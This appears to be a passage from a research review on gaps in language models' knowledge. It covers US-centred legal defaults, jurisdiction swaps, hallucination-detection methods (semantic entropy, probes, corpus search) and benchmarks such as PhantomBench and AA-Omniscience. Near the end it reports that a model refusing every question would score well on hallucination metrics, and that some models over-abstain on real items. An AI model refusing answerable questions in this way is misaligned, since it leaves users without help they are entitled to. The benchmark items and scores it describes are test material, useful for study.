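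Some US answers are also correct elsewhere. Indonesia, for instance, has the same drinking age as the United States in their data. They therefore subtract the share of US answers expected from such overlaps:

US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share

Across the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, a bias of 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

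| Type of US bias | What the model does | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Adds the US answer to a correct local one | 17.5% |
| Selection | Prefers the option that matches the US when several are valid | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the US one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | 1.4% |

Only erasure is clearly a confident error. In one example, a model was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed and gave the date of the US Constitution. In the example of selection, a model was asked in Spanish for the emergency number and answered "911", which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain. Intrusion, the most common type, can be harmless. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model said it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Although the inclusion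 of the United States is telling, this is a sensible reply to someone whose location is unknown.

Another language model sorted the responses into these types, and people who checked 80 of its judgments agreed with 92% of them. The results for law are harder to interpret because the "Law" category has only three questions, and other legal questions, such as those on parental leave and the minimum driving age, are in "State and Country". "Law" shows little US bias (5 points), but the bias in "State and Country" is 30 points.

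Among countries that share a language, the models favoured the more populous ones. In French, they gave answers valid for France more often than expected and answers valid for Haiti and Mali less often. A country's score, where 1 is neutral, rose by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in its number of speakers. Population explained 41% of the variation between countries. This would be expected if larger countries produce more text, although Mor-Lan and colleagues did not measure the amount of text. Models can make similar substitutions between cities or courts within one country, or between periods when they fill gaps in a thin historical record with present-day assumptions.

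### Reasonable guesses and post-training

Defaulting to one country's law could be a good guess about who is asking. The United States has more English speakers than any other country, and most people who write in simplified Chinese live in mainland China. If 40% of the people asking in English were American and no other country had a larger share, a model told to give one answer would be right most often by using US rules every time. A figure like 74.5% is therefore weak evidence of the probability the model assigns to the user being American. The default still gives the wrong law to an immigrant or a tenant on a small English-speaking island.

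This explanation fails for much of what Mor-Lan and colleagues found. Hardly anyone who asks a question in Hebrew or Indonesian wants the US answer, so models must be giving it for some reason other than a guess about the user.

Post-training is a possible cause of the US bias, because Americans may have written or rated many of the examples. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. US bias was higher after tuning in every model family. But the tuned models also listed more answers to each question, and the increase in US bias was closely correlated with the increase in the number of answers (r = 0.95). Tuning may have taught the models to offer several answers and routinely add one for the United States. Tuning also reduced the imbalance between countries that share a language, which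 would be unexpected if it had simply taught the models to prefer American examples.

Wang and Suresh's results for American models are further evidence against a general pull towards US rules. With no system prompt, these models used mainly US rules for only 0.8% of Chinese questions. The two studies are easier to reconcile if the models mostly mention the United States as one country in a list. Mor-Lan and colleagues count a response if it presents the US answer as valid, while Wang and Suresh put answers that cover several countries without favouring one in a separate category.

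Pretraining data could produce the same defaults. English phrases such as "income tax" probably appear most often near the names of US agencies, and their Chinese equivalents near the names of mainland institutions. Companies may also give their online models hidden instructions about a user's region. Neither study can separate these causes, because neither varied the training data.

### Swapped rules when the place is known

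A model can give another place's rule even when the question names the place. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added the country to each question, a larger share of the more accurate models' errors involved the US answer. Among models that got more than 70% right, the correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.64. Because the more accurate models made fewer errors, they didn't necessarily give the US answer more often overall.

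*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep the laws of China, California and Germany apart. Its 6,149 questions are based on 385 sets of facts, in areas such as contract, family and labour law. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on the guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel the contract. In Germany, the contract may need the legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

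In the easiest task, the model must give the conclusion for one named jurisdiction. In a harder one, it must choose the correct set of conclusions for all three jurisdictions from several complete sets. In the hardest, it must match each jurisdiction with its conclusion from a pool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column counts an answer as correct only if all three matches are right.

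| Model | One named place | Choosing a complete set | Matching each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing the rules and knowing which place each rule applies to are separate abilities. Strict scoring only partly explains the low matching scores, since GPT-5.6 was right only about half the time even when each place was scored separately. Picking a complete set is also easier than matching, because one obviously wrong conclusion rules out a whole option.

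Some of the drop may come from how models handle the format of the matching task. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had to agree on the answer to each question before legal reviewers checked it, so it is odd that close successors of two of these models failed most of the matching questions. Claude Opus 4.8's score shows that a model can do the task.

China, California and Germany all have plenty of law online, and the models nearly always answered correctly when asked about only one of them. These swaps therefore happened without a gap in coverage. The model may not have learned any rule for the small island, so naming the island could correct the model's assumption about the place but still leave the notice period wrong.

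Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user lives, or state at the start which country its answer covers. That would let the tenant notice an answer based on US law, but not one that correctly names the island and then gives a neighbouring country's 30-day rule as the island's own.

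## Finding the knowledge boundary from outputs, internal states and corpora

If a model never learned an island's tenancy law and gives a tenant there the notice period from a neighbouring country, the tenant can't tell from the wording of the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in repeated answers to the same question, the model's internal activations, and the training corpus.

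Most of these studies score a method by its AUROC (also written AUC), the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

If a model has no basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time. Simply counting matching answers would treat "30 days" and "thirty days' notice" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

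1. The software samples ten answers to the question.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

If seven of ten answers mean 30 days, two mean 60 and one means 90, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A system could warn the user, or refuse to answer, when the entropy exceeds a threshold. This version uses simple counts, so it works on commercial models that return only text.

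In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes a different one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. The next best method, which asked the model whether its own answer was true, scored 0.698. Asking the model may also work worst where it makes the most errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models detected a smaller share of false statements where they gave fewer correct answers.

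The grouping step can go wrong. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, and the software treated these as different meanings. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and ten answers make 45 pairs. Long answers need even more computation. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had software split each one into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question.

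### Why consistent errors defeat sampling

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as it might with the tenant's 30 days, its answers have an entropy of zero, so sampling won't reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious the problem is. They called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested several detection methods on four open models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

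| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the definition includes only errors with almost no entropy. It can score below 0.5, since some correct answers vary more than these errors do. The lower scores of the other methods are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee them.

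Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this trend continues in today's much larger models, sampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) checked whether errors persisted when the prompt changed. Most did on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, but far more of the errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, were random, which suggests that the models were guessing. Sampling is therefore more promising for detecting errors about medical facts that a model never learned than for detecting myths repeated in its corpus.

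A second model can catch some consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore fed one model's answer into another and trained a probe on both models' activations. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879. A second model would probably help less with the law, because models from different companies often default to the same country's rules.

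### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. To build one, researchers need access to those activations and a set of questions already sorted by whether the model answers them correctly. They run each question through the model and save the hidden state at one layer, which is a list of thousands of numbers. They fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for questions the model gets wrong. They then use this sum as a warning score for new questions.

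Researchers can read the hidden state before or after the model answers. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) explains that reading it beforehand tests whether the model already has a signal that it may be about to hallucinate, while reading it afterwards tests whether the finished answer carries a sign of error. Reading it beforehand takes much less compute because the model does not have to generate an answer.

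Probes can also replace repeated sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state, which doesn't require labeling answers as right or wrong. Like semantic entropy itself, these probes would presumably miss errors that the model makes consistently.

A probe may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. When Tan and colleagues tested probes on a different question set, scores usually fell, and in most cases they fell further for self-consistent errors. A probe trained on trivia might therefore work poorly on tenancy law questions, and training one on tenancy law requires legal questions with known answers.

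Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there, and it produces this error in much the same way as a correct answer about where he worked. The model uses a different process when it makes up a birthplace for someone it has never encountered.

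To sort a model's wrong answers, one study stopped the model from using the name of the person or thing in the question and measured how much its probabilities changed. The study called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 16% were associated. Detection methods scored an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones.

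Part of this difference comes from the definition, which selects errors that resemble correct answers in one respect. But these errors also resembled correct answers when the researchers disturbed other parts of the model, which the definition does not require.

Among the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%. Probes should therefore work best on obscure subjects, which is fairly encouraging for detecting errors caused by coverage gaps. Nobody has tested them on the two kinds of error in the island example. If a model ignores the island's name and gives the usual 30 days, its answer barely depends on the name, so a probe might catch an error that sampling would miss. If the model gives a neighbour's 60 days because its corpus often mentions the two places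 together, the probe could miss the error too.

### Features for known and unknown names

To use a probe, interpretability researchers must choose in advance what to look for. They also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state down into a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognisable concept.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model recognises a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

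A few features separated the groups across all four types of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about names it did not know, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown instead of refusing. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

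This approach works less well for detecting wrong answers. The best feature for distinguishing right from wrong answers in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

A model can also recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. Two correct facts were enough for a name to count as known. If a model has read many travel pages about a small island, its "known" feature may well activate on a question about the island's tenancy law, and could make the model more likely to answer.

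### Searching the corpus

Researchers can also check whether the words of a question and answer appear in the training text. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues did this for two models trained on RedPajama, an open corpus, in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025). They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens with a suffix array, a sorted list of positions in the text that lets software count any phrase quickly. They counted how often each question's runs of one to five tokens appeared in the corpus and averaged the counts. They did the same for shorter runs in the model's answer.

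The counts were a weak signal when used alone. On the two trivia-style question sets, counts for the question had an AUROC of about 0.6, and the model's own token probabilities did better. On a third set, where the answer appears in a supplied passage, counts for the question did not help.

Adding the counts to the token probabilities helped a little. With a small decision tree, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, from 71.2% to 72.8% on the set with passages, and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open, a set of Google search questions. The NQ-Open gain is less impressive than it looks, because a simple cut-off on token probability already scored 64.2% and results varied a lot between runs. The counts also helped the tree pick out faulty outputs that consisted only of "Q:", an error that has little to do with coverage gaps.

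Matching exact words is a poor test of whether a corpus contains a fact. In NQ-Open, 44.4% of the five-token sequences do not appear in the indexed text, although many are ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him". A corpus can contain a long explanation of a rule without the wording of a tenant's question, and it can also contain every word of a wrong answer.

The system in *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks up documents if the names in a question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in the corpus of OLMo 2, an open model. It also checks each sentence the model writes, and looks up documents if the sentence links two names that never appear in the same passage of the corpus. In one test, a model wrote that the mother of the film director Xawery Żuławski was "Anna Żuławski". The two names never appeared together, so the system searched for documents and found the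 right name.

The name check caught about half of the false sentences in a sample of wrong answers (95 of 183 on one question set and 95 of 202 on another). In most of the false sentences it missed, the two names appeared together in the corpus, but the sentence gave the wrong relationship between them. Checking for the stated relationship as well raised the share caught to around 80%, but the system then had to look up documents 39 to 51% more often. The sample contained only wrong answers, so these figures don't measure how often the check would flag true sentences.

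Corpus counts may be most useful for the rarest names. When the names in a question appeared ten times or fewer on average, two systems that relied on the model's own uncertainty did little or no better than a model without any documents, while using the counts clearly improved results.

The same counts seem to work for other models. With OLMo 2's corpus as a stand-in for the undisclosed training data of Llama, Qwen and GPT models, the system beat the best competing method by 2.7 to 14.1 percentage points. This suggests that different companies' corpora overlap a lot, although some of the gain could come from the different way the system wrote its search queries.

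Neither kind of search would help much with a notice period, because "30 days" is not a name and it probably appears near the island's name in a hotel's cancellation policy.

### Mapping 791,060 facts in Arabic and English

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, used repeated sampling to map what models know. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, had a separate language model write a question about each in Arabic and another in English, and tested five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B and 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

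Each model answered every question eight times. The researchers then sorted the facts, separately for each model and language:

- A fact is known if at least 75% of the answers are correct, which means six or more out of eight.
- It is weak if at least 25% but fewer than 75% are correct.
- It is unknown if fewer than 25% are correct, which means none or one out of eight.

Hedged answers never counted as correct. Software graded the rest by looking for an accepted answer in the text. When the researchers compared samples of these grades with a language model's judgments, the software's estimated error rate was 4.6 to 13.4%, depending on the model tested. Most of the errors were correct answers that the software had rejected, so the true shares of unknown facts are probably somewhat lower than reported.

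The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama in Arabic. Even among the most viewed tenth of the facts, at least 58% were unknown for each model. In Arabic, the share of known facts rose from 6.5% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to 12.9% for the 31-billion-parameter one, but 83.1% were still unknown for the larger model.

### How much of the ignorance is shared

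Aijaz and colleagues compared models using Jaccard similarity, the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no facts. Between models from different families, the similarity was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

The contrast arises partly because the same agreement between two models produces a higher similarity for a larger set of facts. Suppose two models each know 20 of 100 facts. If what they know were unrelated, they would share on average 64 unknown facts and 4 known ones. The similarity would be 64/96 = 0.67 for unknown facts and 4/36 = 0.11 for known ones. If they instead shared 72 unknown facts, they would have to share 12 known ones, and the similarities would be 0.82 and 0.43.

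Relative to chance, the models' knowledge overlapped more than their ignorance did. The similarity between the sets of facts they knew was 5 to 12 times the chance level, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for the sets they didn't know. "Knowledge is private" is therefore true only in the sense that most of the facts one model knows are often unknown or weak in another.

The overlap could still let a developer apply one model's list of unknown facts to another model without testing the second one. Between 76 and 99% of the flagged facts were unknown to the second model too. Because most facts were unknown anyway, this share was only 4 to 22 percentage points higher than it would have been if every fact had been flagged.

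A shared coverage gap would produce shared ignorance, but the study doesn't prove that one exists, because nobody searched the models' training data. Open corpora routinely include Wikipedia, so most of these models were probably trained on many of the articles. The facts may have appeared too rarely for the models to learn them, or the models may have stored them without being able to recall them.

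Aijaz and colleagues argue that failed recall doesn't explain the unknown facts, because models never gave the right answer for 91 to 98% of them in eight tries. But all eight tries used the same question. Calderon and colleagues found many stored Wikipedia facts by giving models the original passage up to the fact, which Aijaz and colleagues did not try. A badly written question would also make a fact look unknown to every model. In an audit of 1,500 accepted answers, none contradicted the source, but for 12.1% the supporting sentence didn't fully settle the question.

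### One sample or none

Aijaz and colleagues also looked for ways to make such a map with less computation. A single answer per question was enough to find most unknown facts. When that answer was wrong, the fact was unknown in the full test 91 to 97% of the time. This looks better than it is, because 71 to 88% of all the facts tested were unknown. Telling known facts from weak ones took at least four answers per question.

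Grading that single answer requires knowing the correct one. A developer with an answer key can therefore use the method to map a list of facts, but it can't warn a tenant whose question has no key.

Once trained, a probe does not need an answer key. The researchers trained one for each of three models on 5,000 questions, using the hidden state just before the model began to answer. The AUC was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. Subject popularity alone gave an AUC of at most 0.60 and question length at most 0.58, so the probes must have used other information.

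This was an easier test than real use. Half of the questions were about known facts and half about facts the model got wrong all eight times, with nothing in between. In practice, unknown facts may be far more common. Suppose a model knows 100 of 1,000 facts, and a probe sorts 90% of each group correctly. The probe labels 90 known facts and 90 unknown facts as "known", so only half of those labels are right, compared with about 99% of its "unknown" labels.

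### Hedging in Arabic and English

The models varied widely in how often they hedged on facts unknown to them, but every model hedged less often in English than in Arabic. The table gives the share of unknown facts for which at least one of the eight answers contained a hedge such as "I don't know".

| Model | Asked in Arabic | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
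| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

A question counted as hedged if even one of eight answers contained a hedge, so a user who asks only once would see hedges less often than the reported rate. Someone who asks Llama about an obscure Arabic subject in English would almost never get a warning, although someone asking in Arabic sometimes would. An answer without a hedge is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the fact.

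### Reasoning effort on unknown facts

Aijaz and colleagues found that having a model write out its reasoning before answering recovered only a few more facts. For Gemma 4 12B, the share of facts classed as known rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

They also tested gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort on about 150,000 of the facts. Going from low to medium effort made the reasoning about five times as long and raised the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 14.6%. High effort made the reasoning about four times longer again, but the known share rose only to 16.1% in Arabic and fell slightly in English. The high-effort results are the least reliable because almost half the samples hit the length limit before the model finished reasoning.

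Two of the three reasoning models wrote about twice as much reasoning on facts they did not know as on facts they knew. Gemma averaged 1,062 tokens on unknown Arabic facts and 561 on known ones. At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer, but this is weak evidence by itself because a fact counts as unknown only if the model nearly always gets it wrong. The small rise in the number of known facts is better evidence that extra reasoning helps little here, and it fits Li's finding that reasoning did not help with the most obscure questions.

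Reasoning for longer can lead a model to hallucinate an answer instead of abstaining, which removes a useful warning. Aijaz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which a smaller gpt-oss model did this on some questions.

### The simulated router

A router is software that decides whether a model should answer, abstain or look something up. Aijaz and colleagues simulated one using answers they had already collected. Their router checks one sampled answer. If that answer is right, the model answers again and the user sees the new answer. Otherwise the system abstains. The table gives the results for Arabic questions.

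| System | Correct | Wrong with no hedge | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B with reasoning | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B with router | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B with router | 14.3% | 3.5% | 82.2% |

For Gemma, the router cut confident errors by a factor of 56 and lost only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. But the router checks the first answer against the answer key, which no real system would have. The table therefore shows how well a router could do with a perfect check. A router that relied on a probe or on semantic entropy would miss more errors.

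### From single questions to whole fields

None of these methods can show on its own that a whole field is missing from a model's training data. Sampling, probes and features each score one question or name at a time. A corpus search comes closest to direct evidence because it can show that a statute's title never appears, but only if the corpus is open and the searcher knows which title to look for.

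Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, tried to automate the search for the boundary within a topic. Given a topic, their program has a strong language model write questions for a weaker one. It calculates the entropy of each reply from the token probabilities and earns a reward when the entropy changes sharply from one question to the next. This reward favors questions on both sides of the boundary.

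The program finds where a model is uncertain, which is not always where it is wrong. If the weaker model confidently gives 30 days for every island, the program will place those questions inside the knowledge boundary. Even on existing sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, entropy was only 67 to 70% accurate, averaged across the two types. The target models were also old and small, with 6 or 7 billion parameters.

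Developers can estimate how much of a field a model knows by testing it on a representative sample of questions. If a model fails 180 of 200 randomly chosen questions about an island's statutes, it probably lacks about 86 to 94% of the knowledge such questions test. But someone has to write the questions from the statutes and grade the answers. If the law exists only in print, or the subject is a colonial archive that nobody has catalogued, they have to consult the records first.

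## Whether models tell users where their knowledge ends

Researchers can detect warning signs in a model's activations, but a tenant who asks about a notice period sees only the answer. Two large tests measure whether answers indicate gaps in the model's knowledge. PhantomBench uses questions about things that do not exist, so any confident description is made up. AA-Omniscience uses hard questions that do have answers and deducts a point for each wrong answer.

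### Building 62,411 things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) built the names in *PHANTOMBENCH* from pieces of real ones, so that they would sound real but could not have appeared in any model's training data. To make a term, their software joined parts of two words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", and put the result into an existing term, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, a place or a creative work, it added a distinctive word to a common pattern, producing names such as "Battle for Wagner".

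The software then searched Dolma, an open corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, for each of 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen discarded the 31,001 it found and limited each naming pattern to 20 appearances. That left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names, including about 30,000 medical terms, 725 legal terms and 1,168 historical events.

A phrase that is missing from Dolma can still be real. In a sample of 2,260 phrases, a web search flagged 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma, but leaving out either group barely changed the results. Invented phrases that have a natural reading are harder to handle. Levamisole is a real drug, so a model that explains "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole is making a sensible inference. PhantomBench counts that reply as a hallucination unless the model hedges.

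Jung and Gonen asked language models four kinds of question about each item: whether it exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as abstaining or not. Expressing doubt, asking for context and challenging the question counted as abstaining. The hallucination rate here is the share of all replies that did not abstain. On 120 replies that four people also labelled, Gemini's labels agreed with the people's at least as well as the people's agreed with one another.

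### Questions that take existence for granted

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the full set. On average, they failed to abstain on 16.2% of questions about whether an item existed, about 22% of those about dates, about 29% of those about places, and 33.4% of those about what an item meant.

Gemma 3 12B raises these averages a lot. Its hallucination rate over the four kinds of question was 73.3%, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without Gemma 3, the averages for existence and meaning would be about 10% and 23%.

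Jung and Gonen tested 17 more models on parts of the benchmark. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the 23 models on a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
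| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely accepted an invented term when asked whether it existed, but it defined about two in five of them when the question assumed they were real. People who want help usually ask the second kind of question. For example, a tenant who asks how much notice "the Tenancies Act" requires has assumed that the island has an act of that name.

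Asking a model whether the act exists before asking what it requires might therefore catch some inventions. But PhantomBench asks only about things that don't exist, so denying their existence is always correct. If the island's act does exist and the model never learned of it, the model would also make a confident error by saying there is no such act.

In the published results by category, the six core models averaged 47% on questions about the meaning of invented disease names such as "hemophilia lymphoma", 41% for legal terms and 33% for historical events. They averaged only 22% for a set of mostly made-up single words such as "Airsicol". Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated somewhat more about items that looked more plausible, but the correlations were weak (about 0.2). A disease name made of two real medical words gives a model more information to build an answer from than a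 made-up word does.

Even when a model abstains from answering, its reply may contain false or invented claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies by hand and found these claims in 11. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly expressed doubt that it had happened, but then described a plane supposedly grounded in Atlanta by a train derailment.

### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

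Larger models recall more rare facts, but they were not consistently better at admitting when they didn't know something. Qwen 3 models made up meanings for invented terms 22.8% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 8.0% at 14 billion and 13.7% at 32 billion. For Llama, the rate rose from 26.4% at 8 billion parameters to 50.9% at 70 billion.

The reasoning models did badly on everything except existence. DeepSeek-R1 32B defined 67.0% of the invented terms. Jung and Gonen did not test the same models without their reasoning training, so something other than that training could explain the difference. They found that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low (41.0% against 54.8% on meaning). That comparison is shaky because at medium effort the model finished only 80% of its replies on meaning before reaching the length limit, and the rate excludes the rest.

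Further training on medical or legal text might help a model notice a fake term in its own field. Jung and Gonen compared three models trained this way with the general models they came from, using 1,102 medical and 725 legal terms. The rates are averages over the four kinds of question.

| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
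| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

MedGemma's rate was roughly half its base model's, while the other two specialised models did worse than theirs. SaulLM may have done worse because further training on unfamiliar legal material taught it to answer confidently, an effect that some of the fine-tuning experiments on new facts suggest. But specialised models also go through their own instruction tuning, which could have made them more willing to answer, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. It covers only one legal model and two medical ones, all small, so it shows that specialist training can make this problem worse, but not how often it does.

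### Invented terms as a stand-in for rare ones

If models treat invented terms as they treat rare real ones, researchers could study coverage gaps without writing an answer key for every obscure subject. To test whether they do, Jung and Gonen collected real terms and names that appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus and others that appear at least 500 times. They compared how often eight models abstained on the two groups, for each of the 64 combinations of model, item type (term or name) and question type.

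Models that abstained more often on invented items also tended to abstain more often on rare items (a correlation of 0.777), but the link with common items was weaker (0.306). Some models abstain more than others on everything, but that would raise both correlations. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare items. Jung and Gonen sorted the replies into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting a typing error, and compared the mix using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare items, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

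This is good evidence that a model is about as willing to answer in one case as in the other. It is weaker evidence about errors, because the researchers did not check whether the answers about rare items were true. They also left law out of the test because none of the real legal terms they had collected was rare enough. For every model except OLMo 7B, Dolma is only a stand-in for an undisclosed training corpus. OLMo 7B was trained on Dolma, and its replies followed the same pattern.

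A low hallucination rate on PhantomBench can also come from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest rates among the core models but also tended to abstain more on real, common items. A test of whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge needs questions it can answer as well as questions it can't.

### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics.

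A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on several companies' models to make sure they were hard, and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a 2020 case from the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from several small jurisdictions, many of them islands. Most of the questions are less useful for studying gaps in training data about such places, because many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

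Models answer without search or other tools. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the benchmark's main score is:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

It runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

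hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 5 partly right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 35. Its index is 20, and its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%.

Because an error loses one point, answering is worthwhile whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, which is a fairly lenient standard for a drug dose or a legal deadline. The model is also told in the prompt that admitting it doesn't know is better than being wrong. Few people say this to a chatbot, so models may well guess more in everyday use than they do here.

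### Low hallucination rates from frequent refusal

A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that in November 2025 this would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested. Only three models scored above zero on the index: Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

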